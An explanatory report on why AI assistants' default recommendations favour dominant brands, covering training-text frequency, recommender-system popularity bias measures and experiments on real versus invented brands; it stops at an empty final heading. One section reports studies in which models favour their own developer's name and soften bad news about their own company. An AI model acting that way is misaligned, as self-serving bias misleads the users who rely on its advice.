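# How Training Data Popularity Shapes the Default Choices of AI Assistants

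## How an assistant answers when the request leaves the choice open

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini which product to buy, where to eat and which software to build on. Many of these requests name little more than a category. Someone who types "recommend a running shoe" has left out their budget, the kind of running (road, forest trail, racing), the country where the shoe has to be on sale, and any preference for brand or colour. This request is underspecified, meaning that several options would satisfy it and its wording does not show which one the user would prefer. The assistant usually picks one anyway. The option it names, recommends or installs in such cases is its default choice.

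An option can be a brand, a single product, a shop, a place, a programming language or an online service. Here, "maker" means the company or people behind an option, and "developer" means the company that builds the AI model, such as OpenAI or Google. Researchers have begun to ask whether default choices favour options that already dominate their markets, and whether this happens because those options appear so often in the models' training text.

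Real requests look much like the running-shoe example. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,528 requests for commercial advice from two public archives of chatbot conversations. They put 117 of these, about physical products, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with some search results. The median request was eight words long after the researchers had removed the very specific ones. Their coding scheme lists details a user might add: a budget, technical features, an intended use, a location, or a brand to seek or avoid. They give "best sword" as an example of a request with none of these.

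Assistants mostly recommend a product and ask a clarifying question in the same answer. Of 836 responses from the three consumer services, 700 recommended at least one product or brand. Among those 700, a clarifying question appeared in 82% of ChatGPT's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 97% of the AI Overviews, although a language model did the labelling and its labels for clarifying questions agreed only moderately with human labels. The user therefore sees the default choice before being able to mention foot width or budget. ChatGPT also recommended more firmly than Gemini, expressing a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of its answers that made a recommendation, compared with 7% of Gemini's.

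Shops and websites also steer buyers, but they choose from a list. A retailer has its stock, a search engine has an index of pages, and a recommender system (the software that suggests films on a streaming service) has an inventory to rank. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can name brands without such a list. Nobody can therefore check the list to see which brands were left out.

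### From training text to a brand name

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software selects one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If an answer so far reads "for most runners I would suggest the", the brand that comes next depends on probabilities shaped by three stages of training.

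In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus of web pages, books, forum posts and code, and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 40% of the passages that run "the best running shoe is the" continue with one brand, a model that minimizes the penalty will give that brand a probability of about 40% after those words. An option's exposure in training, meaning how often the text mentions it, can therefore affect the answer. The effect also depends on context, so a brand mentioned very often on basketball pages may not become much more probable in a sentence about marathons.

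After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer them by training it, still on next-token prediction, on a much smaller set of requests paired with example answers. The model learns the form of a recommendation from these examples, which might be four names with a reason for each, or a single name and a question. It may also learn which brands to name, if the people who wrote the examples chose brands they knew.

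In preference optimization, human raters or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one common method, trains directly on these pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this stage. Nothing in the procedure refers to brands, but it will make the model more likely to choose famous options if raters trust answers full of familiar names, and less likely if they reward answers that match a specialist product to a need.

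The software then samples a token, which need not be the most probable one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three brands have hypothetical probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they appear in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the first brand's share rises to 66%, and as the temperature approaches zero its share approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature can therefore turn a modest lead in probability into nearly all of the recommendations, without any change to the model.

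### Answering from memory and answering from the web

The answers described so far come from the model's weights alone. Most consumer assistants can also search. The system sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the returned pages to the model's input, so the probability of each brand now depends on what those pages contain. The answer can include a shoe released last month even if the training text never mentioned it.

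In tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini each displayed at least one web source with about 79% of their answers. When the researchers used OpenAI's model through its API, the interface for programmers, they could also see which pages the search had returned. A search returned 37 pages on average, and the finished answer cited three. The data cannot establish which of those pages shaped the recommendation.

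Web search does not remove the advantage of well-known options, because reviewers write about shoes people have heard of and search engines rank some reviewers above others. But this advantage reaches the answer through search results rather than training text, and a study of one route may mislead about the other. Malthouse and colleagues turned web search off to measure the models' own recall, so their results are direct evidence about training but less direct evidence about what a shopper sees in an app.

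### Four causes that can produce the same answer

For *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked three models about running shoes in March 2025. Nike was the most frequent brand in two models' answers, and Brooks was the most frequent in the third's. A result like this could have at least four causes.

Rienecker and colleagues list frequency in the training text first among the possible causes of an assistant's default choices, along with positive associations in the text and feedback from users. They argue that frequency is a cause but do not test it.

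Product quality could also explain these recommendations. Nike and Brooks may make shoes that suit many runners, and good shoes attract reviews, which makes their names more frequent in the training text. Because quality and fame are correlated in ordinary data, counting recommendations can't separate their effects. That requires cases where the two don't go together, such as identical product descriptions under different brand names.

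A developer's preference for its own products matters less for shoes than for phones, browsers and cloud computing, which AI developers sell themselves. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) tested seven models on programming tasks and found that they mostly favoured services from Google and Amazon when the request named no provider. Google develops models and sells cloud services, but it is also among the most written-about companies in the world, so a preference for Google could come from either the developer favouring its own products or Google's popularity in the training data.

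*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) separates self-preference from the effect of training frequency, at least for word associations. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to attach either "GPT" or "Gemini" to each word in a list of good and bad words. Through the API, with nothing to identify which model it was, GPT-4o showed no significant preference. After a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its pairings favoured GPT. After an instruction that it was Gemini, 0.2% did. The weights and training text were the same throughout, so frequency cannot explain the reversal.

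The models in that experiment are old, but a related tendency shows up in newer ones. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler about bad news concerning their own company than about other companies' bad news, but the study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The largest effect, xAI's, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means wholly favourable to one's own company and wholly unfavourable to the rest. Neither experiment tested shopping advice, so they make this third cause plausible for product recommendations but don't show that it affects them.

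The last cause is payment and manipulation by makers. ChatGPT now carries advertising in more than 40 countries. OpenAI wrote in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads are labelled, are separate from the answers and do not influence them. This is the company's own assurance about a business that brings in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Makers can also try to get into the answer without paying the developer, by writing web pages designed for assistants to pick up, which marketers call generative engine optimization. If such pages later end up in a training corpus, they also raise the product's frequency in the training data, and the two causes become hard to tell apart even in principle.

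### The argument that assistants entrench dominant options

The worry about default choices rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Dominant options get the most mentions in the text on which developers train models.
2. Frequent mention makes a model more likely to choose an option.
3. An open request contains nothing that would correct this tendency.
4. Many people use the same few models, so the effect on markets is large.

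Therefore, assistants entrench the options that already dominate.

Each premise needs different evidence. To test the first, a researcher would ideally count brand names in a training corpus and compare the counts with sales. Commercial developers seldom publish their corpora, so Malthouse and colleagues instead collected outside signals of visibility: press mentions, online conversation, search interest and Wikipedia page views. The premise is less certain than it sounds because popularity has several meanings. For example, a cat food can lead its market in sales while hardly anyone writes about it.

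The second premise is causal, so establishing it requires experiments that vary the name, or how often training text mentions it, and hold everything else fixed. A correlation between fame and recommendations is not enough, because quality could cause both.

The third premise could be tested by comparing bare requests with detailed ones. It also assumes that fine-tuning, web search and clarifying questions leave the tendency in place, though each could counteract it. Clarifying questions help only if users answer them. In 49 of the 67 purchase conversations examined in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the user sent no further message about the purchase. This is weak evidence that users often stop discussing a purchase after the first answer, because over half the conversations concerned lodging, some records may break off early,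 and the records come from Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers.

The fourth premise combines three things that researchers can measure separately: how many people ask, whether they act on the advice, and whether the models give them all the same recommendation. Even a single assistant does not recommend the same product to everyone. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a request to ChatGPT, two answers shared on average only 18% of the products they listed between them. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, and two lists of different products can still feature the same brand.

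### How many people ask

A few models serve many people. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February, 49% said they use chatbots. ChatGPT was the most common, at 44% of adults, followed by Gemini at 24% and Copilot at 17%. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users worldwide.

A 2025 analysis, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite, found that roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations were requests for product and service recommendations. If that share still holds and each weekly user has at least one conversation, people have at least 20 million such conversations a week.

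Estimates of how many Americans plan to use AI for holiday shopping vary widely. Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans said they did not plan to, up from 49% the year before. A YouGov survey reported in KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026) found that 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, while EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a figure from the company Impact that 69% of US consumers planned to use it over the season. These figures measure intentions and come from differently framed questions. For past behaviour, Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey by the marketing-software company Semrush, in which 57.5% of US adults who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's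 recommendation. A single purchase was enough to count, so this figure is weak evidence of how often people buy this way.

Programmers hand over more of the work to coding agents, assistants that write and run software themselves and may choose the libraries (ready-made code) and services it depends on. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional programmers between May and July, 90% used such agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found lower daily use in April. 37% of all respondents and 40% of programmers used AI agents at work every day, and the overall rate was up from 14% in 2025. Neither survey's figures measure how often programmers left the choice of library to the agent. Use is concentrated here too. In the JetBrains survey, 39% of programmers used Anthropic's Claude Code, 21% used GitHub Copilot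 and 16% used OpenAI's Codex.

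## What popularity bias means in recommender research

Researchers were studying why recommender systems keep suggesting already popular items long before chatbots gave shopping advice. They worked mostly with films, music and books, and they call the problem popularity bias. Here the term means recommending popular options more often than their fit to users' needs justifies. The definition includes fit because a popular option can also be the right one to recommend.

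Recommender research has no agreed definition of popularity bias. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* and found several meanings in use. Some papers apply the term to any emphasis on popular items, and some to the skewed data on which a system trains. Others reserve it for an excess. In *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021) call a system biased when it favours popular items "even more than their popularity would warrant". Klimashevskaia and colleagues object that this is hard to apply. If a shop shows the same ten bestsellers to everyone, it is unclear how often their popularity would have warranted it. They propose using the term only when the focus on popular items makes the system less valuable or harms somebody involved, such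 as a user or a maker. Under this definition, researchers must name the harm, which many of the reviewed papers never do.

Multiple-choice questions allow a cleaner separation because they have correct answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), a test of 22 models, counts a choice as biased only when the model picks a popular option over a less popular correct one. Each option gets a popularity score between 0 and 1, based on Wikipedia. One of the study's three main measures is the average popularity of the chosen options minus that of the correct ones. A model that answers every question correctly scores zero on this measure, even if all the correct answers are famous. Counting only how often it picks well-known options would make it look biased in that case.

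Recommendations can't be checked against a list of correct answers, and whether a popular item is a good one can depend on circumstances. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which 382 people used a simulated hotel-booking site. In the low season, when every hotel had rooms, a simple list of the most popular hotels produced the highest average satisfaction. In the high season, the popular hotels were full, and a system that combined several kinds of information did best.

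### One hundred users and one answer

Suppose 100 people send an assistant the same short request, and there are three options. The first is best for 40 of them, the second for 35 and the third for 25. The assistant can't tell which option is best for which person. If it always names the first option, it gives 40 people their best option and misses 60. Any other single answer does worse, since the second would miss 65 people and the third 75.

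But an option that is best for 40% of the people now gets 100% of the exposure. Each of the 100 answers is the best available guess for the person who receives it, but the set as a whole is far more concentrated than the people's needs, so it shows popularity bias by the definition above.

Variety alone doesn't help these users. If the assistant picks at random, naming the three options 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, an expected 34.5 people get their best option (0.40 × 40 + 0.35 × 35 + 0.25 × 25), fewer than the 40 before. To get above 40 with a single recommendation, the assistant has to learn something about the person asking.

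### How researchers measure it

Three common measures describe the recommendations as a whole. Let p(i) be the popularity of item i, usually the number of people who have rated or bought it. Let r(i) be the number of times the system recommends item i, N the total number of recommendations, and n the number of items in the catalogue.

Average recommendation popularity is the mean popularity of whatever the system recommends. When all users get lists of the same length, it is

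Σ r(i) × p(i) / N.

Catalogue coverage is the share of items that the system recommends to anybody at all:

(number of items with r(i) above 0) / n.

An item counts as covered whether it appears once or ten thousand times, so researchers often add the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. To compute it, sort the items from least to most recommended and let k be an item's position in that order. Then

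Gini = Σ (2k − n − 1) × r(k) / (n × N).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue gets all of it. With three items, the maximum is two thirds.

The table below shows each measure for the 100 users, where an option's popularity is the number of people it suits best. The two random rows give expected values.

| What the assistant does | Average popularity | Coverage | Gini | People who get their best option |
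|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first option | 40 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Picks at random, equal chances | 33.3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Picks at random, 40/35/25 | 34.5 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 | 34.5 |
| Names each person's best option | 34.5 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 | 100 |

The last two rows are identical on all three measures, but one assistant serves every user and the other serves about a third of them. The assistant with perfectly equal exposure serves users worst. Abdollahpouri and colleagues made the same objection using two hypothetical algorithms that recommend the same items equally often but to different people.

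Their remedy, called calibration, was to compare each user's recommendations with that user's own history. The idea appears in an earlier paper from the same group, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019). Someone who has rated 70 popular films and 30 obscure ones can reasonably expect recommendations with roughly that mix, but many algorithms recommend almost entirely popular films.

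The 2021 version sorts items into three bands: a few very popular items that attract about 20% of all ratings, a middle band with about 60%, and a long tail of obscure items that share the last 20%. Say a user's history is 30% popular, 20% middle and 50% tail, and the recommendations are 70%, 30% and 0%. Call these two mixes P and Q, and their average M. The user popularity deviation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them,

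½ Σ P × log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q × log(Q/M).

With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common. This user's score is about 0.32.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score can be the same for a list that is too obscure as for one that is too popular, and that it ignores differences in popularity within a band. The paper instead compares the whole popularity distributions of a user's history and recommendations. At the median, for example, it measures the share of the user's history that is less popular than the median recommendation. If that share is half, the two distributions agree at that point, and if it is higher, the recommendations are too popular for that user.

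When they tried this on a modern recommender with four datasets, the recommendations were well matched to users' tastes on one (visits to places in Tokyo) and slightly too obscure on the other three, which covered films and beer. Only about 45% of the average user's history was less popular than the recommender's median item. Steering every user away from popular items by the same amount more than doubled the calibration error on two of the four datasets. So a system can recommend many popular items and still give users fewer than they like. Correcting for popularity across all users, on the assumption that bias always favours popular items, may make recommendations worse.

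### Why conventional recommenders drift towards the popular

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which relies only on records of who rated or bought each item. A user is shown films liked by people with similar records. This works badly for items with few records. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) report in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation* that 95.75% of possible user-film pairs have no rating in MovieLens 1M, a standard test dataset of a million film ratings. For a book dataset they used, the figure is 99.8%. A film with five ratings shares hardly any raters with other films, so the algorithm has almost no evidence for recommending it. "Frequently bought together" lists also work badly for items with few purchases, because the combinations bought most often usually include a bestseller.

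Accuracy scores add to the drift. Developers often tune a system for precision, the share of its recommendations that match choices held back from users' records. Precision averages over users, so the easiest way to raise it is to satisfy the majority. In the example above, a developer who scored the three possible answers this way would always choose the first.

The third cause is that the data come partly from earlier recommendations. People tend to click on items near the top of a list, and the next version of the system trains on those clicks. An item that nobody saw collects no clicks, so the algorithm can fail to distinguish it from an item that people saw and didn't want. (Language models trained on text written by earlier models could in principle repeat this loop.) Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that many papers cite such reinforcement as a danger without measuring anything over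 time. They do report a large field test at a North American retailer, in which a recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular products more, so sales became more concentrated overall.

The resulting skew can be extreme. In the MovieLens 1M data, Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that 111 films, under 3% of the total, had received just over 20% of the ratings. One common kind of collaborative filtering, which matches items to similar items, drew all of its recommendations from those films, and two other algorithms drew about 64% and 74%. The 2019 paper grouped users by taste and found that every algorithm tested gave the worst matches to the fifth with the most obscure tastes, even though those users had rated more films than the others and so provided more data about their preferences.

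It is uncertain how general this is. Other teams repeated the 2019 study with music and with books, and the music study found no clear difference between groups of users. Daniil and colleagues reran all three studies and traced much of the disagreement to evaluation strategy, which includes the choice of which items an algorithm may recommend during the test. The same algorithm, trained on the same data, could show popularity bias under one strategy but not another.

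### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend films using what it learned in training, without any ratings data. This might make popularity bias worse, since people write far more about famous films. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, using models that are now several generations old. They prompted each model with films a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten more, excluding any that the user had already seen or that came out after 2008. They did this for five samples of 1,000 users and compared the models with two kinds of collaborative filtering.

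Their measure of bias, the log popularity difference, is the average logarithm of popularity among the recommended films minus the same average for the films in the user's history. Zero means the two averages match, and a positive number means the recommendations are more popular than the films in the user's history. They use logarithms because a few blockbusters have so many ratings that a plain average varies widely depending on which of them are in the sample. The hit rate reflects how often the ten recommendations included films held back from the user's record.

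| Recommender | Log popularity difference | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular films | 1.455 | 0.014 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar items | 0.957 | 0.282 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 0.067 |
| Collaborative filtering, similar users | 0.630 | 0.411 |
| Claude 1 | 0.565 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 0.054 |
| Random films | −4.020 | 0.001 |

Three of the four language models were less biased than either conventional system. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's typical recommendation had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the typical film in the user's history, compared with 2.6 times for filtering by similar items. But the language models did not solve the problem, because they were still moderately biased and mostly wrong about what people watched. They were also much less accurate than the conventional systems. Filtering by similar users had a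 hit rate five times GPT-4's, partly because it could use everyone else's ratings, which the language models did not have.

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) state in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* that language models used as recommenders inherit popularity bias and amplify it, even when the prompt asks for diversity. They tested Qwen-max and a small Llama model on films from MovieLens-20M and books from Goodbooks-10k. Their explanation is that the models treat "diverse" as a request for different genres and then fill each genre with famous titles.

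Their numbers support this only in part. They measured long-tail coverage, the share of all niche items (the least popular 80%) that appeared in at least one user's list. When the prompt asked for diversity, coverage fell from 3.6% to 2.7% for Llama on films, which fits their argument. It rose in the other three cases: from 1.3% to 5.8% for Qwen-max on films, from 69.6% to 81.3% for Qwen-max on books, and from 31.9% to 62.8% for Llama on books. In a separate comparison, where the prompt already included items' popularity ranks, adding a request for diversity lowered coverage for both models. A fair summary is that asking for diversity is unreliable, since the results are too mixed to conclude that it does not work.

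### What a prompt can change

Lichtenberg and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with instructions. Telling the model to match the popularity of what the user had watched before reduced the difference from 0.392 to 0.341 for GPT-4 and from 0.377 to 0.181 for Claude 2.1, but both models lost some accuracy. Telling the model to recommend "indie, niche, or less well-known movies" overshot. GPT-4's difference fell to −0.972, meaning its recommendations were much less popular than the films users had watched, and its hit rate dropped from 0.081 to 0.005. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because a good obscure film that isn't in the MovieLens catalogue counts as a miss.

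A master's thesis from Aalto University, *Decoupling popularity bias and user fairness in LLM-based recommendation systems*, found a similar pattern across 434,880 prompts based on MovieLens-1M. Telling the model outright to exclude popular films reduced accuracy by up to 65%. A milder instruction, which the thesis calls "temporal-diverse", lowered the log popularity difference by 0.6 and reduced accuracy by only 1%. Giving the model a mix of films the user liked and disliked raised accuracy by 42%.

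FairLRM, the method Luo and colleagues propose, also adds information. Its prompt labels films as popular or niche and includes which kind the user mostly watches, with a request for more of that kind. For Qwen-max on films, long-tail coverage was 6.2%, barely different from 5.8% with the diversity prompt. The recommendations came closer to the target mix of popular and niche films, with a miscalibration score of 0.302 against 0.384 (lower is better). The accuracy score, which rewards placing a relevant film near the top of the list, more than tripled. In the earlier example, the FairLRM prompt would give the assistant some information about which of the 100 people is asking, whereas a request for diversity would only instruct it to vary its answers.

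### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what each study used for comparison. Lichtenberg and colleagues compared language models with conventional recommenders and found less popularity bias in the language models. Luo and colleagues compared prompts with one another and included no conventional recommender, so their results can't show whether a language model is better or worse than one. The two findings are compatible. All four language models in Lichtenberg and colleagues' 2024 study recommended films that were more popular than those in the users' own histories, which is amplification in the ordinary sense, but three of them did so less than collaborative filtering.

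The choice of measure can reverse a result even within one dataset. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on books, music and films. GPT-4's book recommendations had an average popularity of 40, slightly below the 44 of the most accurate collaborative filter, so GPT-4 looks less biased on that measure. But its lists covered only 45% of the catalogue, against 85% for the filter, and its recommendations were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 against 0.69. It avoided the biggest bestsellers but recommended the same moderately known books to many people. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) used another measure, comparing how often less popular items appear among a model's wrong and right predictions, and concluded that the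 bias persists.

The choice of dataset matters at least as much as the wording of the prompt. With a plain prompt, Qwen-max reached 1.3% of the niche films in one collection and 69.6% of the niche books in the other, a gap far larger than any effect of wording. Models may also have seen MovieLens in training. Di Palma and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 had memorized about 81% of MovieLens-1M, compared with 13% for a large Llama model. Good film recommendations from GPT-4 might therefore come partly from recall of the test data. Some datasets also include very few users with niche tastes. Under one of the two thresholds that Luo and colleagues used, only nine of the 138,493 users in their film data counted as niche.

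Finally, popularity bias can differ between models from the same company. In the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.682 and GPT-4 had a bias of 0.392 with the same prompt. Neither figure should be taken as an estimate for today's assistants.

Almost all of these tests gave the model a record of the user's tastes, but a request for "a running shoe" comes with no such record. The closest equivalent in recommender research is a cold start, when a system knows little about the user. Di Palma and colleagues repeated their comparison for users with at most ten recorded choices. On music and books, GPT-4 still recommended less popular items than the best collaborative filter. On films, it recommended more popular items, with an average popularity of 103 against the filter's 65. For users in general, its film recommendations had been slightly less popular than the filter's, at 96 against 100.

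## From frequency in training text to a preferred name

The argument that assistants entrench dominant options starts from the claims that training text mentions these options most often and that frequent mention makes a model more likely to choose an option. Both claims are easier to check with the OLMo models because Ai2, the research institute that builds them, publishes their training text, so anyone with enough storage can count the names in it.

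### Counting names in 7.4 trillion tokens

For *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) searched the whole pretraining corpus of two OLMo models, about 27 terabytes of text. They randomly sampled 5,000 each of people, places, organizations, artworks and products from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They measured each entity's exposure by counting how many times the corpus mentioned it under any of its names. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out names that commonly refer to something else, such as "Us", which is listed as a name for the United States but is usually a pronoun.

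Within each of the five types, the researchers kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000. They dropped those in between because comparing every pair among all 5,000 entities would have taken about 750 million prompts.

They asked the models about popularity in two ways. The direct method asked for a score from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. The pairwise method named two entities, asked which was more popular, and took the majority of three answers. To turn the pairwise results into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity i a strength s(i) and assumes that i beats j with probability

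s(i) / (s(i) + s(j)).

The strengths that best fit all the results give the ranking.

They compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between an entity's positions in two rankings of n entities without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings have a ρ of 1, opposite rankings have a ρ of −1, and unrelated rankings have a ρ of about 0. For example, if two rankings of four shoes differ only in the order of the top two, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

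The table shows how closely each measure matched exposure. Values in every column except the last are averages over the five types. The smaller model has 7 billion weights and the larger has 32 billion.

| Measure compared with exposure | All entities | Least-mentioned half | Most-mentioned half | Products only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 | 0.688 |
| Smaller model, direct score | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 | 0.580 |
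| Smaller model, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, direct score | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 | 0.708 |
| Larger model, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 | 0.722 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. The correlations they report don't test this directly, because none compares the models' judgements with page views. The larger model's pairwise ranking did correlate more strongly with exposure than page views did.

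The way the researchers chose the entities also accounts for much of the high correlation in the first column. A measure that ranked all 200 frequent names above all 200 rare ones, but ordered the names within each half at random, would have an expected correlation with exposure of 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in rank lies between the two halves. A score of 0.795 is therefore only slightly better than a measure would get by just separating very common names from very rare ones.

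For competition between brands, the results within each half matter more. The models seem to be good at telling a very common name, like Nike, from a very rare one, like that of a shoe company that started last year. But two established shoe brands would both be among the frequent names. For the most-mentioned products, the correlation between the larger model's pairwise ranking and exposure was only 0.434, so mention counts leave most of the order among well-known products unexplained.

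The study supports a rough version of the first claim, since entities that people often look up on Wikipedia also tend to appear often in the training text. But the correlation was weakest for products, at only 0.343 among the 200 most-mentioned. Page views also measure curiosity rather than sales. Malthouse and colleagues found that, once they accounted for search interest and the other signals of visibility, page views added little to predictions of which brands models recommend.

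The second claim gets much less support, because the study measured the models' judgments of what is popular, not their choices. A model can correctly judge that Nike is more popular than Brooks and still recommend Brooks to a marathon runner. The study is also correlational. Text that frequently mentions Nike will include sentences describing it as a huge company, and a model could learn Nike's popularity from these sentences rather than from the number of mentions.

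Later stages of training can also change which brands a model recommends. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) found that preference optimization shifted brand recommendations in three open training pipelines, even though the preference data contained almost no brands.

### The same fact with the famous name first

Frequency also affects which facts a model recognizes. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He et al., 2025) tested this with relations that hold in both directions. For example, "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona" and "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona" express the same fact, so a model that knows it should accept both.

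The researchers counted names in an 11-terabyte version of OLMo's training text and looked for pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000 times. The names in each pair belonged to siblings, spouses, twinned towns or places that share a border. The researchers gave a model each fact in both orders, with up to 36 variations of the names, and credited the model if it accepted any of them.

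An OLMo model with 32 billion weights accepted 70.9% of the marriages when the famous spouse was named first, and 45.0% of the same marriages when the obscure spouse was named first. For siblings, the figures were 78.6% and 67.5%. The gap shrank as the rarer name became more common, and disappeared when both names were frequent. Border facts at the rarest level showed no significant gap, possibly because the model accepted only about 14% of them in either order. Models from Meta and Alibaba, whose training text is private, showed a similar pattern.

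This comparison is better controlled than a correlation between fame and knowledge, because the fact and both names stay the same and only the order of the names changes. But every statement in the test was true, so a model that is more likely to agree with any sentence beginning with a famous name would produce the same result as one that recalls more about famous names.

The finding suggests that a model may have learned something useful about a little-known brand but fail to use it in a recommendation, depending on how the question is phrased. It doesn't show how often this happens with products. He and colleagues gave the model both names and asked it to confirm a fact, whereas someone asking for a running shoe expects the assistant to supply the brand.

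### One known brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) directly tested which products models choose from sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. The real products were CeraVe's moisturizer and cleanser, an exfoliant from Paula's Choice and a sunscreen from EltaMD. To make sure the invented names were unknown, they removed any that had more than 100 Google results or for which a model gave specific product details. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in English and Chinese. The prompts described a 25-year-old programmer with oily, acne-prone skin and asked for a recommendation from the list.

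In the first of four sub-experiments, all ten products had the same ingredients, price, rating (4.5 out of 5) and number of reviews (5,000). The models picked the one real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with about 10% expected if they had ignored names.

The second compared one real and one invented product and gave each either good or bad specifications.

| Real brand's specifications | Invented brand's specifications | Real brand chosen |
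|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 96.6% |
| Bad | Bad | 96.7% |
| Good | Bad | 95.8% |
| Bad | Good | 3.0% |

The name decided almost every tie, but it almost never rescued the worse product.

The third sub-experiment tested how large an advantage the invented brand needed to win. With no advantage, it won between 3.6% and 6.0% of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, it won 64.3% of the time when the advantage was in rating, 66.8% in price, 77.3% in ingredients and 79.7% in number of reviews. Larger advantages raised these rates fairly little. From these results, Chu and Hou estimate that the invented brand wins half the time with a lead of 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews.

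The 0.075-star figure comes from drawing a straight line between the win rate with no lead and the win rate at the smallest lead tested, and finding where it crosses 50%. No trial used a lead of 0.075 stars. The figure implies that the smallest lead tested was about 0.1 stars, the difference between ratings of 4.5 and 4.6. The models may have been responding to any visible difference in the ratings, in which case the exact threshold means little.

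The results behind this average also differed widely between models. At the smallest rating lead, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 22%. Claude chose it less than half the time at every rating lead tested, and never more than 42.5%.

In the fourth sub-experiment, the models ranked lists of ten products while the researchers varied brand, position in the list and quality (rating, price and reviews combined). Quality accounted for 82.4% of the variance in rank, position for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%.

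Chu and Hou repeated the first and third tests on USB-C cables and AA batteries, whose quality is easier to compare before buying. Anker and Duracell won every tie against nine invented brands. With the smallest rating lead, the invented brands beat Duracell 67.3% of the time and Anker 43.4%. Chu and Hou suggest that a stronger presence in the training data protects Anker, but they did not measure either brand's presence.

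### What the 1.2% depends on

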